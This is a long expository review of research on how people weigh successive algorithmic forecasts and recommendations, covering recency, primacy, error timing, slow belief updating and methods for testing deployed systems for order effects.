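| Monday and Tuesday agreed | 3.21 |
| Monday and Tuesday differed | 3.07 |
| Tuesday was accurate | 3.35 |
| Tuesday was inaccurate | 2.93 |

The comparison was not quite even, because revisions averaged 1.5 inches while the errors in the main trials were always 2 inches. Those errors also always crossed the 6-inch threshold, so a student who followed the forecast gave the wrong advice. A revision alone did not cause this. Still, inaccuracy reduced trust more than revision did in most of the comparisons across the three experiments, so Burgeno and Joslyn's advice that forecasters not sacrifice accuracy for consistency is reasonable.

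Lower trust does not show how much weight people gave each forecast. The decision screen also repeated Tuesday's forecast but not Monday's, which would encourage students to use the later one. And the correct weight differed between experiments because the trials followed different patterns.

| Experiment | Example of an inaccurate revised forecast | What past revisions implied | Best weight on Tuesday's forecast |
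| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 inches, then 5; 7 fell | Nothing about the remaining error | 100% |
| 2 | 3 inches, then 5; 7 fell | The revision was too small | 150% |
| 3 | 7 inches, then 5; 7 fell | The revision was too large | 50% |

These weights come from the main trials, using the revision test described earlier. A student who always relied entirely on Tuesday's forecast would have been right in the first experiment, reacted too little in the second, and reacted too much in the third. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about trust, but a low trust rating after a revision is not evidence for or against recency bias.

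### Following a trend

People can also read a trend into two forecasts. Burgeno and Joslyn cite work by Hohle and Teigen, who found that people expect a revision to continue in the same direction. If a snow forecast rises from 4 inches to 6, people expect the next one to be higher still.

Someone who follows the trend goes beyond the latest forecast, which amounts to giving the earlier one a negative weight. This differs from giving the latest forecast too much weight in an average, because an average of 4 and 6 can't exceed 6, however much weight the 6 gets. The table shows four ways of responding to a flood forecast that rises from 50% to 80%.

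| Response | Weight on 50% | Weight on 80% | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averages the two | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Expects part of the rise to reverse | 30% | 70% | 71% |
| Accepts the latest forecast | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Expects the rise to continue | −20% | 120% | 86% |

An estimate of 86% is a sign of trend-following, but an estimate of 71% is ambiguous. The person may have held on to the earlier forecast, or may believe that the model overreacts to new data. A researcher could tell these apart by asking what the person expects the next forecast to be.

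Trend-following can be correct. If forecasters hold back part of a change to look consistent, as in the windstorm, their next revision will probably go in the same direction, as in the forecasts Nordhaus studied. Following the trend is a mistake if the forecast is already efficient.

Reading a trend into separate opinions is a mistake if their order is arbitrary. Suppose three equally reliable models score a patient at 60, 70 and 80. Someone who extends the trend by another 10 points will estimate 90, or 50 if the scores arrive in the opposite order. The average is 70 in both cases. The two estimates differ by 40 points, twice the difference for someone who adopts the last score. A test for recency could therefore find a large effect because people have mistaken several sources for one.

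Hohle and Teigen's finding is about successive forecasts from one source. Whether people also see trends in scores from different algorithms is an open question.

### Algorithms that change their recommendations

An experiment with real algorithmic advice suggests that people prefer an advisor that seldom changes its recommendation. In *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022), participants tried to earn as many points as possible by repeatedly choosing one of ten boxes, each with its own average payoff. They had 70 choices in each task before the boxes changed. The analysis covered 587 people, who first completed three tasks alone. Some then completed three more alone, while the others received a recommendation before every choice.

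The algorithm learned from the payoffs of the boxes that the participant chose. It then recommended the box with the highest value of

expected payoff + φ × uncertainty about that payoff

The algorithm mostly recommends the box that has done best so far when φ is low (exploitative), and often recommends boxes that the participant has rarely tried when φ is high (explorative). The researchers used φ values of 0.4, 1.4 and 3.3. In simulations without a human, the algorithm earned the same average payoff, about 61 points, at the lowest and highest values, and 62 at the middle value.

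| Advice in the second phase | Choices matching the recommendation, out of 70 | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 58.9 |
| Exploitative (φ = 0.4) | 57 | 60.4 |
| Balanced (φ = 1.4) | 54 | 60.8 |
| Explorative (φ = 3.3) | 35 | 60.0 |

People's choices matched the explorative algorithm's recommendations far less often, although it performed as well as the exploitative one when each worked alone. Payoffs did not differ significantly between the three groups that received advice. Participants with the exploitative or balanced algorithm had significantly higher payoffs than those without advice, while the gain with the explorative algorithm fell just short of significance.

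People can match a recommendation without following it, because an exploitative algorithm often recommends the box they would have chosen anyway. Such an algorithm would score more matches even if nobody paid attention to it. To address this, Bao and colleagues also used a model of each person's own learning to estimate that person's willingness to follow advice. In the published version of the study, Danwitz and colleagues (2025) conclude that people were more likely to follow exploitative, consistent algorithms, possibly because they took consistency as a sign of competence. People did not prefer algorithms whose tendency to explore matched their own.

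The experiment did not vary consistency on its own. An explorative algorithm also recommends less familiar and riskier boxes, so people may have been avoiding the risk. The recommendations also concerned a series of choices, so a change from one box to another was not a revised prediction about a single case.

Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the latest algorithmic recommendation always has too much influence. A hospital model that changes a patient's risk score after new test results may lose credibility with a nurse who values consistency, even if the new score is better. Burgeno and Joslyn's findings suggest the same, but their evidence comes from weather forecasts. An experiment to test this would need to hold the new score constant, vary only the previous score, and measure how closely the nurse's decision follows the new one.

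## Judging an algorithm by its latest errors

A nurse who uses the same risk model every day learns how often it is right. If the model makes a bad mistake this morning, the nurse may rely on it less this afternoon, even after months of correct scores. Researchers have tested whether an error does more harm when it comes early or late, and their results appear to conflict. They are easier to reconcile once we know how someone who weighs every outcome equally would react.

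### What equal weighting predicts

Suppose a bank clerk starts using a new fraud detector. What the clerk has heard about it is worth as much as ten past alerts, eight of them right, so the clerk expects 80% accuracy. Each new alert adds one hit or one miss to the count, and

expected accuracy = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses a statistical model called the Beta-Binomial model as a benchmark for how people should learn about an AI's accuracy. The model assumes that the accuracy stays the same.

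If the first alert is wrong, expected accuracy falls to 8/11, or 73%. If ten correct alerts come first, it rises to 18/20, or 90%, and an error then lowers it to 18/21, or 86%. The early error causes a larger drop because the clerk has less other evidence at that point. But if ten correct alerts follow the early error, expected accuracy also ends at 18/21.

| The clerk's expected accuracy | Error on the first alert | Error on the eleventh alert |
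| --- | --- | --- |
| Just before the error | 80% | 90% |
| Just after the error | 73% | 86% |
| Average over the eleven alerts | 80% | 87% |
| After all eleven alerts | 86% | 86% |
| Correct alerts needed to regain the level before the error | 4 | 9 |

Only the figures taken after all eleven alerts show how the clerk judges the same record in two different orders. A researcher who compared the immediate drops, or the averages over the session, could report a primacy effect in a clerk who has none.

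Suppose instead that the clerk has a recency bias, with a fixed learning rate of 0.2. The clerk's estimate moves a fifth of the way towards 100% after each hit and towards zero after each miss. An error lowers the estimate by 16 points if it comes first and by 20 points if it comes last, because the estimate is higher by then. After all eleven alerts, the estimate is 96% if the error came first and 78% if it came last. A smaller drop after a late error is therefore evidence against this kind of recency bias, but not evidence of primacy.

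How far the first error should lower the clerk's estimate depends on how firm that estimate is. If the initial 80% is based on a hundred past alerts, the error should lower it by less than one percentage point. If it is based on the equivalent of a single alert, the error should halve it to 40%.

People's reliance on an algorithm can change even more unevenly than their belief about its accuracy, because they often have to either follow a recommendation or reject it. Suppose the clerk is right 75% of the time without help and follows the detector only when expecting it to do better. After the early error, the clerk expects the detector to be right less than 75% of the time and stops following it, but after the late error, the clerk still expects 86% accuracy and keeps following it.

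A clerk who keeps watching the detector after an early error will start following it again after two correct alerts, but one who stops watching will stay at 73% indefinitely, because they never see the evidence that would correct their first impression. An early error can therefore do lasting harm even if the clerk weighs every outcome equally.

### Experiments on early and late errors

*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments on how people use a predictive algorithm after it makes a substantial error. An error early in their use of the algorithm caused a large and lasting drop in reliance, while an error after long use caused a smaller, temporary one. When users had more control over how to use the predictions, the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect.

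Equal weighting predicts the larger drop after an early error. The lasting harm could come from people abandoning the algorithm, as in the clerk's case. This might also explain why control mattered, though that explanation is a guess based on the idea that people who can use a prediction in part have less reason to give up on the algorithm and can keep learning about it.

The effect of a late error was too brief for equal weighting to explain, because the clerk needs nine correct alerts to get back to 90%. Like the children in Schlottmann's study, people may instead have had a fairly stable opinion of the algorithm and a short-lived reaction to its latest result.

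In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) measured trust and reliance separately. They had 208 people judge each of 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Reported trust fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered. Reliance fell only after early errors and also recovered.

In the clerk's example, expected accuracy similarly drops after either error, but reliance drops only after the early one. Kahr and colleagues offer a related interpretation, that people build up trust while a system performs well and then tolerate an occasional error. Their participants received advice on every case, so those who stopped following it could still see what it recommended. This may be why the harm from an early error did not last.

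Neither study shows that people gave early errors too much weight. But the smaller reaction to late errors is evidence against a strong recency bias, at least the kind that a fixed learning rate produces.

### A severe error at the end

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a fair test of order, because people gave their opinion of the AI only after seeing its whole record. The 364 participants imagined they were either military operators looking for threats or social media moderators protecting children. Each saw 14 images that an AI had labelled, said whether they agreed with each label, and then learned whether it was correct.

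The AI made either no mistakes or a single mistake, which came on the first image, on the last image or somewhere in between. All the mistakes were false alarms, which the researchers had classified as severe or minor using ratings from another 117 people. Participants rated their trust in the AI only once, from 1 to 5, straight after the last image.

| Position of the mistake | Average trust, severe mistake | Average trust, minor mistake |
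| --- | --- | --- |
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| In between | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No mistake | 3.40 | 3.26 |

Across severe and minor mistakes combined, average trust was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. This difference of 0.10 is smaller than the 0.14 difference between the two groups who saw no mistakes, whose experience should have been the same.

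The case for recency therefore depends on the severe mistakes. Trust was 0.26 points lower when a severe mistake came last than when it came first, but this evidence is borderline. The study split participants into 16 groups of about 23 people, and even with the military and social media settings combined, the difference is just under two standard errors (assuming groups of equal size).

Freel and colleagues found that timing still had a significant effect when they left out the groups that saw no mistakes (p = 0.047), but it no longer mattered significantly more when mistakes were severe (p = 0.08). In the military setting, trust was significantly lower after a severe final mistake than after a minor mistake or none. But they do not list a significant difference between a severe mistake at the end and one at the beginning, which is the comparison that isolates timing. They found no significant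 differences in the social media setting.

The single rating also can't show how long any effect lasted. Participants who saw the mistake first had a chance to change their minds over the next 13 correct labels, and one described the AI as going from a "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Participants who saw the mistake last saw no correct labels after it, and their trust might have recovered if they had seen even one.

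Related studies also found conflicting effects of timing. Freel and colleagues cite one experiment in which a robot's failure reduced trust most when it came at the end of a task, and another in which severe errors did the most harm at the beginning. A student conference abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance reports that people trusted an AI more after an early error than after a late one, but gave its advice similar weight in both cases.

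Kahr and colleagues also found that a late error lowered trust but not reliance. A late error may therefore affect what people say about an algorithm more than how far they follow it. An organisation that surveys staff just after a serious failure could misjudge how much they will rely on the system the following week.

### Identical records from an AI, a person or dice

In the experiments on error timing, people saw the algorithm's results one at a time. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) instead showed people complete records. The researchers recruited 900 people online and, as planned, excluded the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%, leaving 810.

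Three groups of participants saw the same 24 records, each made up of eight outcomes that were either successes or failures. For each record, participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success, and they could earn a bonus for a correct decision. One group was told that the records came from an AI's predictions of share prices, and another that they came from a person's predictions. The third was told that the successes were dice rolls that beat a fixed but unknown number.

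The records came in matched sets. For example, a record might start with five successes and then alternate between failure and success:

S S S S S F S F

One counterpart swapped every success and failure to test how people react to the success rate. Another reversed the order to test how they react to timing. The table shows how much each change affected the share of records for which participants counted on a success.

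| Source of the record | Mostly successes instead of mostly failures | Successes late instead of early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | +56 points | Close to zero |
| Person | +61 points | Close to zero |
| Dice | +30 points | −14 points |

For the AI, the number of successes mattered far more than their position. Position had a small negative recency effect, meaning that people were slightly more willing to count on the AI when its failures were recent, as if a success were due. In a regression, late successes lowered the odds that people would count on the AI by about 18%, which would turn an even chance into 45%. An exploratory analysis found this tendency mainly among people who scored lower on tests of reasoning.

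Herold and colleagues conclude that people react more strongly to a person's success rate than to an AI's. Their evidence is mixed, because the difference between 61 and 56 points was not significant (p = 0.19), but a regression using every decision found a significant difference. Both point figures are far above the figure for dice.

Yet the dice group had good reason to pay attention to the success rate. If the number to beat is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, the chance of success on the next roll is 70% after six successes in eight rolls and 30% after two successes in eight. To be right as often as possible, participants should always have counted on a success after a mostly successful record and never after a mostly unsuccessful one. The effect would then have been 100 points instead of 30.

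The AI has no such clear benchmark, because participants did not know how much AI models differ in their ability to predict share prices. The yes-or-no question also hides small changes in belief. Someone whose confidence in the AI falls from 80% to 70% because of two late failures will still rely on the next prediction. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest recency bias, but a strong one should have shown up in the nearly 13,000 decisions used to test the effect of timing.

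Recency may have been absent because participants saw all eight outcomes together and made one decision. This resembles the end-of-sequence response that often weakens or removes a recency effect. Participants also had not experienced the failures themselves. A nurse who has had to deal with a false alarm may react differently from someone who reads the word "failure" in a list.

Participants did react to their own recent results. After the 24 records, they learned how many of their decisions had been right, then chose whether an AI or a person would supply one final record. The researchers had arranged the outcomes so that the most common answers were mostly right for half the participants and mostly wrong for the rest. Among those who had seen the AI's records, 65% chose the AI again after favourable outcomes and 47% did after unfavourable ones. Among those who had seen a person's records,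 25% chose a person again after favourable outcomes and 12% did after unfavourable ones. The effect of feedback did not differ significantly between the two sources.

These scores were poor evidence about either source because they depended on which outcomes the researchers had selected. People may similarly blame an algorithm for a bad result that came mostly from luck or their own decision.

### Learning too slowly

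Biswas and colleagues made the most direct comparison between people's beliefs about an AI and the equal-weighting benchmark. They had 240 US adults use one simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, with ten trials of each task. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials, and its errors were in random positions.

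On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

To calculate how much each belief should change, the researchers needed to know how firm people's opening beliefs were. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. If a belief is worth n past observations, the gap between those two figures should be 1/(n + 1). For example, the bank clerk would go from 80% to 82% after a correct answer or to 73% after a wrong one. The gap is 9 points, or about 1/11, so n is 10.

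Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the benchmark implied. The estimate was 0.52 under the strictest rules for excluding inconsistent answers and 0.47 to 0.49 under looser ones.

Suppose someone expects an assistant to be 80% accurate and gives that belief the weight of ten observations. The assistant then gets three out of ten grammar questions right. The person's estimate should fall to 11/20, or 55%. If each answer moves the estimate only half as far as it should, the estimate falls to 67.5%. These half-sized changes add up to half the total change whatever the order of the answers, so the person is learning slowly but shows no recency or primacy effect.

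The true shortfall may be smaller than a half. The benchmark relies on people's predictions of their own reactions, and random error in those predictions makes the actual changes look weaker than they are. An average of one half could also come from people who leave their belief unchanged half the time and update fully otherwise. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) examines this distinction between inertia and learning.

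The result does not rule out a recency bias either. Biswas and colleagues' main analysis combines all ten trials, so it can't show whether people underreacted at the beginning and overreacted near the end. Because the errors were in random positions, the same data could be used to check this.

Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. When someone's belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their opening belief in the next was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality because the tasks were unrelated and the assistant's accuracy differed between them. But participants knew they were using the same assistant, and they could reasonably suspect that a system that makes many grammar mistakes might also plan trips badly. Carryover becomes a problem when it persists despite evidence that the system's skills differ. It could also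 spread recency bias, since a belief distorted by a late error in one task would affect the opening belief in the next.

Changes in belief had a modest effect on reliance. When belief was 10 points higher, the odds of letting the assistant answer were a little under a fifth higher, which would raise an even chance to about 54%. At that rate, the clerk's drops of 7 and 4 points would reduce reliance by only 3 and 2 percentage points. Experiments with a few hundred people could easily miss such a small difference, so finding no drop in reliance after late errors is weak evidence that those errors had no effect.

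### Learning without the right answers

In all these studies, people learned at some point whether the algorithm had been right. But a nurse may never find out whether a patient would have recovered without treatment. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens without such feedback.

In the first two experiments, students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer, which the student felt unsure about. The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's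 answer to the fifth question.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students learned the right answers | Students did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four right | 95% | 90% |
| Two right | 80% | 88% |
| None right | 61% | 89% |

When students received no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The two columns come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, so differences between the groups could have contributed to the contrast between the columns. A third experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not.

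The third experiment also included a harder test, in which the assistant argued for the wrong answer to a last question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. Among students who had conversations with the assistant and received feedback, 67% accepted the wrong answer if the assistant had previously been right, and 21% did if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

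Some students in the third experiment saw only a short message that named an answer without arguing for it. The assistant's record affected whether they followed the message too, but only when they received feedback. With feedback, 25% followed the message if earlier ones had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Students therefore did not need a conversation to learn from the record, although conversations did make the assistant more persuasive overall.

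People can sometimes notice errors without help. On the first question of the first two experiments, before the assistant had a track record, students who disagreed with it adopted its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. They felt confident on these questions, so they probably knew enough to see through some of the false arguments. But noticing these errors did not make them more cautious on the last question, where they knew less.

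Jones and colleagues also found that trust was high from the start and fell when feedback revealed errors. In a fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisors more often than human ones (83% compared with 65%). If people start with high expectations of an AI, the errors they miss are particularly dangerous because those errors don't lower their expectations.

The 61% who followed an assistant that had been wrong four times may have been acting reasonably. Someone with the clerk's opening belief would still expect 8/14, or 57%, accuracy after four misses, so following the assistant would make sense if they were unsure of their own answer. We would need to know how firm the students' opening beliefs were before calling the behaviour irrational.

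These experiments do not show whether the latest error has extra influence, because the planned comparisons concern the number of correct answers, not their order. The assistant that was right half the time argued for two right and two wrong answers in random order, so researchers could do a small test of whether students followed it less often when the wrong answers came last.

### Which danger is greatest

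Recency bias is most likely to cause harm when someone has followed an algorithm's results case by case, sees a severe error and must make an important decision straight away. The evidence for this is limited. The reaction may fade after a few more cases, but by then a hospital's managers, for example, may already have voted to remove the algorithm.

Early errors matter most when people can abandon an algorithm and will then see no more of its predictions, which is a particular risk during a trial period. Suppose ten clinics each test a model that is right 90% of the time, and drop it if its first prediction is wrong. On average, one clinic will drop it and never find out that it was unlucky. This looks like primacy, but asking staff to weigh early errors less would not fully solve the problem. They also need to see how the model would have performed after they stopped using it.

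In long-term use, the greatest danger is probably that people update their judgment of the algorithm too little, especially when outcomes arrive late or not at all. This danger grows when the model version changes. Biswas and colleagues found that people learned slowly even when they saw the correct answer after every trial, and Jones and colleagues found almost no learning when people never saw it. These effects are larger or more consistent than those suggesting that the latest error has too much influence.

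A response to one of these dangers can make another worse. For example, if a hospital plays down a model's latest error to prevent overreaction, nurses who already learn too slowly will take even longer to notice that the model has become less accurate.

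## How to test a working system for recency bias

Existing experiments give little direct evidence on whether people overweight the latest of several algorithmic recommendations. An organisation can test for this in its own system by showing people the same recommendations in different orders.

1. Establish whether users see separate predictions about one case, revisions of one forecast, or a record of hits and misses.
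2. Before looking at any data, write down the weight each item should get. For four equally accurate and independent models, it is a quarter each.
3. Randomly assign people to see identical items in different orders, and keep the labels, wording and timing the same.
4. Compare judgments only after everyone has seen every item.
5. Count how many decisions depend on the order, and estimate what the wrong ones cost.

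People should respond as they do at work, because asking for a judgment after every item can itself produce a recency effect.

Swapping the order of forecasts doesn't work for revisions, because Friday's flood forecast uses data that Monday's lacks. The tester can instead keep Friday's forecast at 80% and randomise whether Monday's was 50% or 70%. If people's final estimates are 2 points higher with the higher Monday figure, they give Monday's forecast a weight of 10%. That weight should be zero if Friday's forecast is efficient, meaning it already accounts for everything useful in Monday's. But if past outcomes show that Monday's forecast deserves a weight of 30%, people are giving it too little and have a recency bias.

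The second step matters because an order effect is hard to interpret without a benchmark. In *Time for an Update*, Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz (2024) showed 297 people made-up results from 4 to 12 studies of a hypothesis, all on one screen in chronological order. They varied the latest result and used a regression to separate its effect from that of the overall share of positive results. People's belief in a hypothesis was 1.65 percentage points higher when the latest result was positive. Schreiner and colleagues point out that giving the latest result extra weight may be sensible, because a later study can build on earlier ones.

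Detecting a small effect takes a large sample. Suppose nurses' estimates for the same patient have a standard deviation of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference between two orders at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital needs about 44 nurses per order. For a 2-point difference, it needs almost 400 per order. The hospital needs fewer nurses if each one judges many patients, with the order randomised separately for each patient.

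### A worked example

In this invented example, four equally accurate and independent models score two patients, and nurses should call a doctor if the risk is 70 or above. Patient A has three scores of 60 and one of 90, which average 67.5, so nurses should not call. Patient B has three scores of 80 and one of 50, which average 72.5, so they should call. The hospital randomises where the outlying score appears in the sequence and asks nurses for one risk estimate after the last score.

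| Position of the outlying score | Average estimate for patient A | Average estimate for patient B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 65 | 73 |
| Second | 67 | 75 |
| Third | 66 | 74 |
| Fourth | 72 | 68 |

Moving the outlying score from first to last raises the estimate for patient A by 7 points and lowers the estimate for patient B by 5. The average change is 6 points, a fifth of the 30-point gap between the outlying score and the others. The last score therefore gets 0.2 more weight than the first.

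A regression estimates the weight of every position at once:

estimate = constant + w₁ × first score + w₂ × second score + w₃ × third score + w₄ × fourth score

Here it gives weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant of zero. The fourth weight is easy to check by hand. On average, estimates for patient A are 5 points lower than those for patient B, but with the outlying score last they are 4 points higher, a swing of 9 points. The outlying score is 30 points above the others for patient A and 30 below for patient B, a total difference of 60 points. Dividing 9 by 60 gives 0.15, which is how far the fourth weight exceeds the average weight of 0.25.

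Reordering one patient's scores reveals only the differences between the weights, because the total of the scores stays the same. Estimating the sum of the weights requires comparing patients. These two patients' average scores differ by just 5 points, so a real test should include patients whose risks differ more.

If nurses write down their own estimate before seeing any scores, that estimate becomes another term in the regression. Rebholz and colleagues propose a method that includes this term and lets the weights vary between people and cases. It avoids a weakness of the usual weight-of-advice measure, which can take extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, someone who starts at 66, receives advice of 67 and settles on 69 has a weight of advice of 3.

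You can instead fit a learning rate by taking the first score as the starting estimate, trying rates between 0 and 1, and keeping the one with the smallest total squared error. With a rate of 0.4 and the 90 in second place, the predicted estimate for patient A goes from 60 to 72, then 67.2, then 64.3, compared with an actual average of 67. Across all eight averages, 0.4 gives the smallest total squared error.

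*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) uses a third option, a single number that shifts weight towards the end or the beginning of a sequence. A value of zero gives every item equal weight, which no fixed learning rate can do for four items.

| Rule | Weights from first to last | Total squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 58 |
| Each score counts a third more than the one before | 0.16, 0.21, 0.27, 0.36 | 20 |
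| Learning rate of 0.4 | 0.22, 0.14, 0.24, 0.40 | 13 |
| A separate weight for each position | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.40 | 4 |

A model with a separate weight for each score has the most freedom to fit the data, so its smaller error doesn't prove that the nurses lack a fixed learning rate. Adding a fifth score would test this better. With a learning rate of 0.4, the fourth of five scores should still have a weight of 0.24, more than any earlier score. If nurses instead react briefly to the newest score, as the children in Schlottmann's study did, the fourth should count no more than any of the first three.

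The weights also don't show why the last score counts more. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), which estimates similar weights for language models, notes that a final weight depends on both how strongly an item counted when it arrived and how much of that influence remained. The nurses may have overreacted to the fourth score or partly forgotten the first three.

Order also changes decisions in this example. If every nurse gave the average estimate, putting the outlying score last would cause a needless call for patient A and a missed call for patient B. With a random order, each error would occur a quarter of the time. If a missed call does 20 times as much harm as a needless one, patient B accounts for 95% of the harm, even though the weights are the same for both patients.

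A real test should count individual decisions, because nurses differ and their average can fall on one side of the threshold while many of them fall on the other. If 30% of nurses call with one order and 50% with the other, order affects at least 20% of decisions. The true share could be higher, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. The hospital should also use a representative sample of patients, because both patients here are close to the threshold. The same bias would rarely affect the decision for a patient with scores around 40.

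### What logs can and cannot show

Suppose the hospital runs no experiment and finds the same weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 in its logs. Those weights would be exactly right if the fourth model always ran after the laboratory results came in and had half the error variance of the others. Without randomisation, the hospital can't tell whether the extra weight on the last score is justified or a bias.

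The cases may also differ. A patient who is getting worse may have a high last score and look ill, so the nurse might call the doctor without reading the score. One check is to add scores that arrived *after* the decision to the regression. If a score that the nurse could not have seen appears to influence the call, the regression is probably picking up something else about the patient. *Continuous Evolution of Statistical Estimators for Optimal Decision-Making* used this idea in an experiment, checking its method by looking at the weights on cues that people had not yet seen.

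Users who stop reading early cause another problem. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) re-examined a well-known finding that Israeli parole boards approved about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. Approvals took 7.4 minutes on average and rejections took 5.2. Glöckner simulated an unbiased judge who hears cases in random order but doesn't start one that would run into the break. With five minutes left, 46% of the cases that would be rejected still fit, but only 12% of those that would be approved. The simulated approval rate fell about as steeply as the real one.

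Similarly, if nurses stop reading once the answer seems clear, the logs will contain fourth scores mainly for difficult patients. An analyst should compare only cases in which the nurse saw every score, and even these cases may be unusual. Deleting the last few entries of each session to tidy the data can enlarge the false effect, as it did in Glöckner's simulations.

Sinha, Asija and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Detection of Cognitive Biases in Actions of Users from Their Logs*, tried to diagnose biases in individuals from logs alone. They trained a neural network to predict what 244 marketing analysts would do on a web platform, and measured how much the predictions depended on each of the six previous visits. After comparing each analyst with the users' common pattern, they labelled 79% as anchored to early visits and 12% as having a recency bias. The other 9% were inconclusive.

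These labels are weak evidence of bias, because differing from other users is not a mistake. An analyst whose work never changes has good reason to keep doing what worked on the first visit. Sinha and colleagues cite as an advantage that their method classifies more users than a simpler one, which left about 70% unclassified. But they had no correct answers to check against, so we can't tell whether the extra classifications are right.

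Logs are more useful for estimating how much harm a given bias would do. The hospital can take the four scores of every past patient, apply the weights from its experiment to them in all 24 orders, and count how often the estimate falls on the wrong side of 70.

### Natural experiments

Logs can also provide good evidence of bias when the order is arbitrary. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) used this approach to study whether one decision affects the next. US immigration courts assign asylum cases to judges at random, and the judges generally hear them in the order they were filed. In an experiment with loan officers in India, researchers had randomised the order of the files.

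Asylum judges were less likely to approve a case if they had approved the previous one. The difference was 0.5 percentage points in the full sample and up to 3.3 points in some groups of judges. To convert such a difference into reversed decisions, Chen and colleagues use the formula

share of decisions reversed = −2βa(1 − a)

where a is the overall approval rate and β is the change in the chance of approval after a previous approval. If β is −0.033 and judges approve half of all cases, order reverses about 1.7% of decisions.

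The order of algorithmic advice might depend on which server finishes first. The hospital should check that this order is arbitrary, because patients with long records may take some models longer to process. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* describes a bank where an electronic system set the order of credit applications. The researchers still tested whether repayment rates varied with the time of day, which would have meant that riskier applications arrived at particular times. The hospital could check whether patients' ages, average scores and outcomes are similar whichever model reports last.

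Short logs can also make people seem to alternate between following and rejecting advice when they have no such tendency. Suppose a bank clerk follows 5 of 10 fraud alerts, in random order. If the clerk followed one alert, 4 of the other 9 are also ones they followed, so the chance that they followed the next is 44%. If they rejected the first, the chance is 56%. Adjusting for each clerk's average over the same ten alerts introduces this difference into the analysis, which could hide a real tendency to repeat the last decision. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving the current decision out of the averages.

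### Patterns that look like recency bias

Even in a randomised test, the latest item can have an unusual influence for reasons other than recency bias.

| Pattern | Comparison that separates it from recency bias |
| --- | --- |
| Justified discounting: old items really are less informative | Repeat the test with a process that people know is stable. The extra weight on the latest item should disappear. |
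| Trend following: people expect a rise or fall to continue | Show 60, 70 and 80 in that order. Look for estimates above 80. |
| Negative recency: people expect a reversal | Check the direction. After a miss, reliance on the model rises instead of falling. |
| Contrast: the current case looks different beside the previous one | Keep the current patient's scores fixed and vary the previous patient. |

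Comparing fitted learning rates across environments can show whether people adjust to how stable a process is. In the first experiment of *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, the average rate was about 0.4 in a stable environment and 0.6 in a changing one. People adjusted in the right direction, but either rate could still be too high for its environment.

Negative recency and contrast are hard to tell apart because both push a judgment away from the previous case. But negative recency is the expectation of a reversal, which forms before someone sees the next case, while contrast requires seeing both cases. A tester can therefore help separate them by asking for a prediction before showing the next patient's scores.

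When only decisions are available, Chen and colleagues suggest looking at the last two. If people expect reversals, an approval should be least likely after two approvals, somewhat more likely after a rejection and then an approval, and more likely still after an approval and then a rejection. If people contrast a case only with the one just before it, the case before that should make no difference. If they are trying to meet a quota, only the number of approvals should matter. Chen and colleagues think expected reversals explain their results best but could not rule out contrast.

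The previous case can influence the next decision through its content or through the decision the person made about it. *Quantifying effects of inattention on serial dependence in numerosity and orientation judgments* fits a model with separate weights for the previous evidence and the previous response, each of which can be positive or negative. A hospital could do the same by including both the last patient's scores and the nurse's last decision in its regression.

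### The belief update gate

Fitting models of learning to individuals is much less reliable when each person sees only a few outcomes. This problem was serious in a 2026 reanalysis of the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. The reanalysis covers 7,200 reports of how likely an AI assistant was to be right next time, ten from each of 240 participants in each of three tasks.

*The Belief Update Gate* found that 67.3% of the reported beliefs did not change after feedback, and 76.4% changed by less than 5 percentage points. The reanalysis then compared the changes with those that Bayes' rule implies. A slope of 1 in this comparison means that reports moved as much as they should on average.

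| Reports included | Updating slope |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.49 |
| Excluding sequences best described as never updating | 0.68 |
| Only sequences with at least two changes | 0.72 |
| Only reports that changed | 0.95 |

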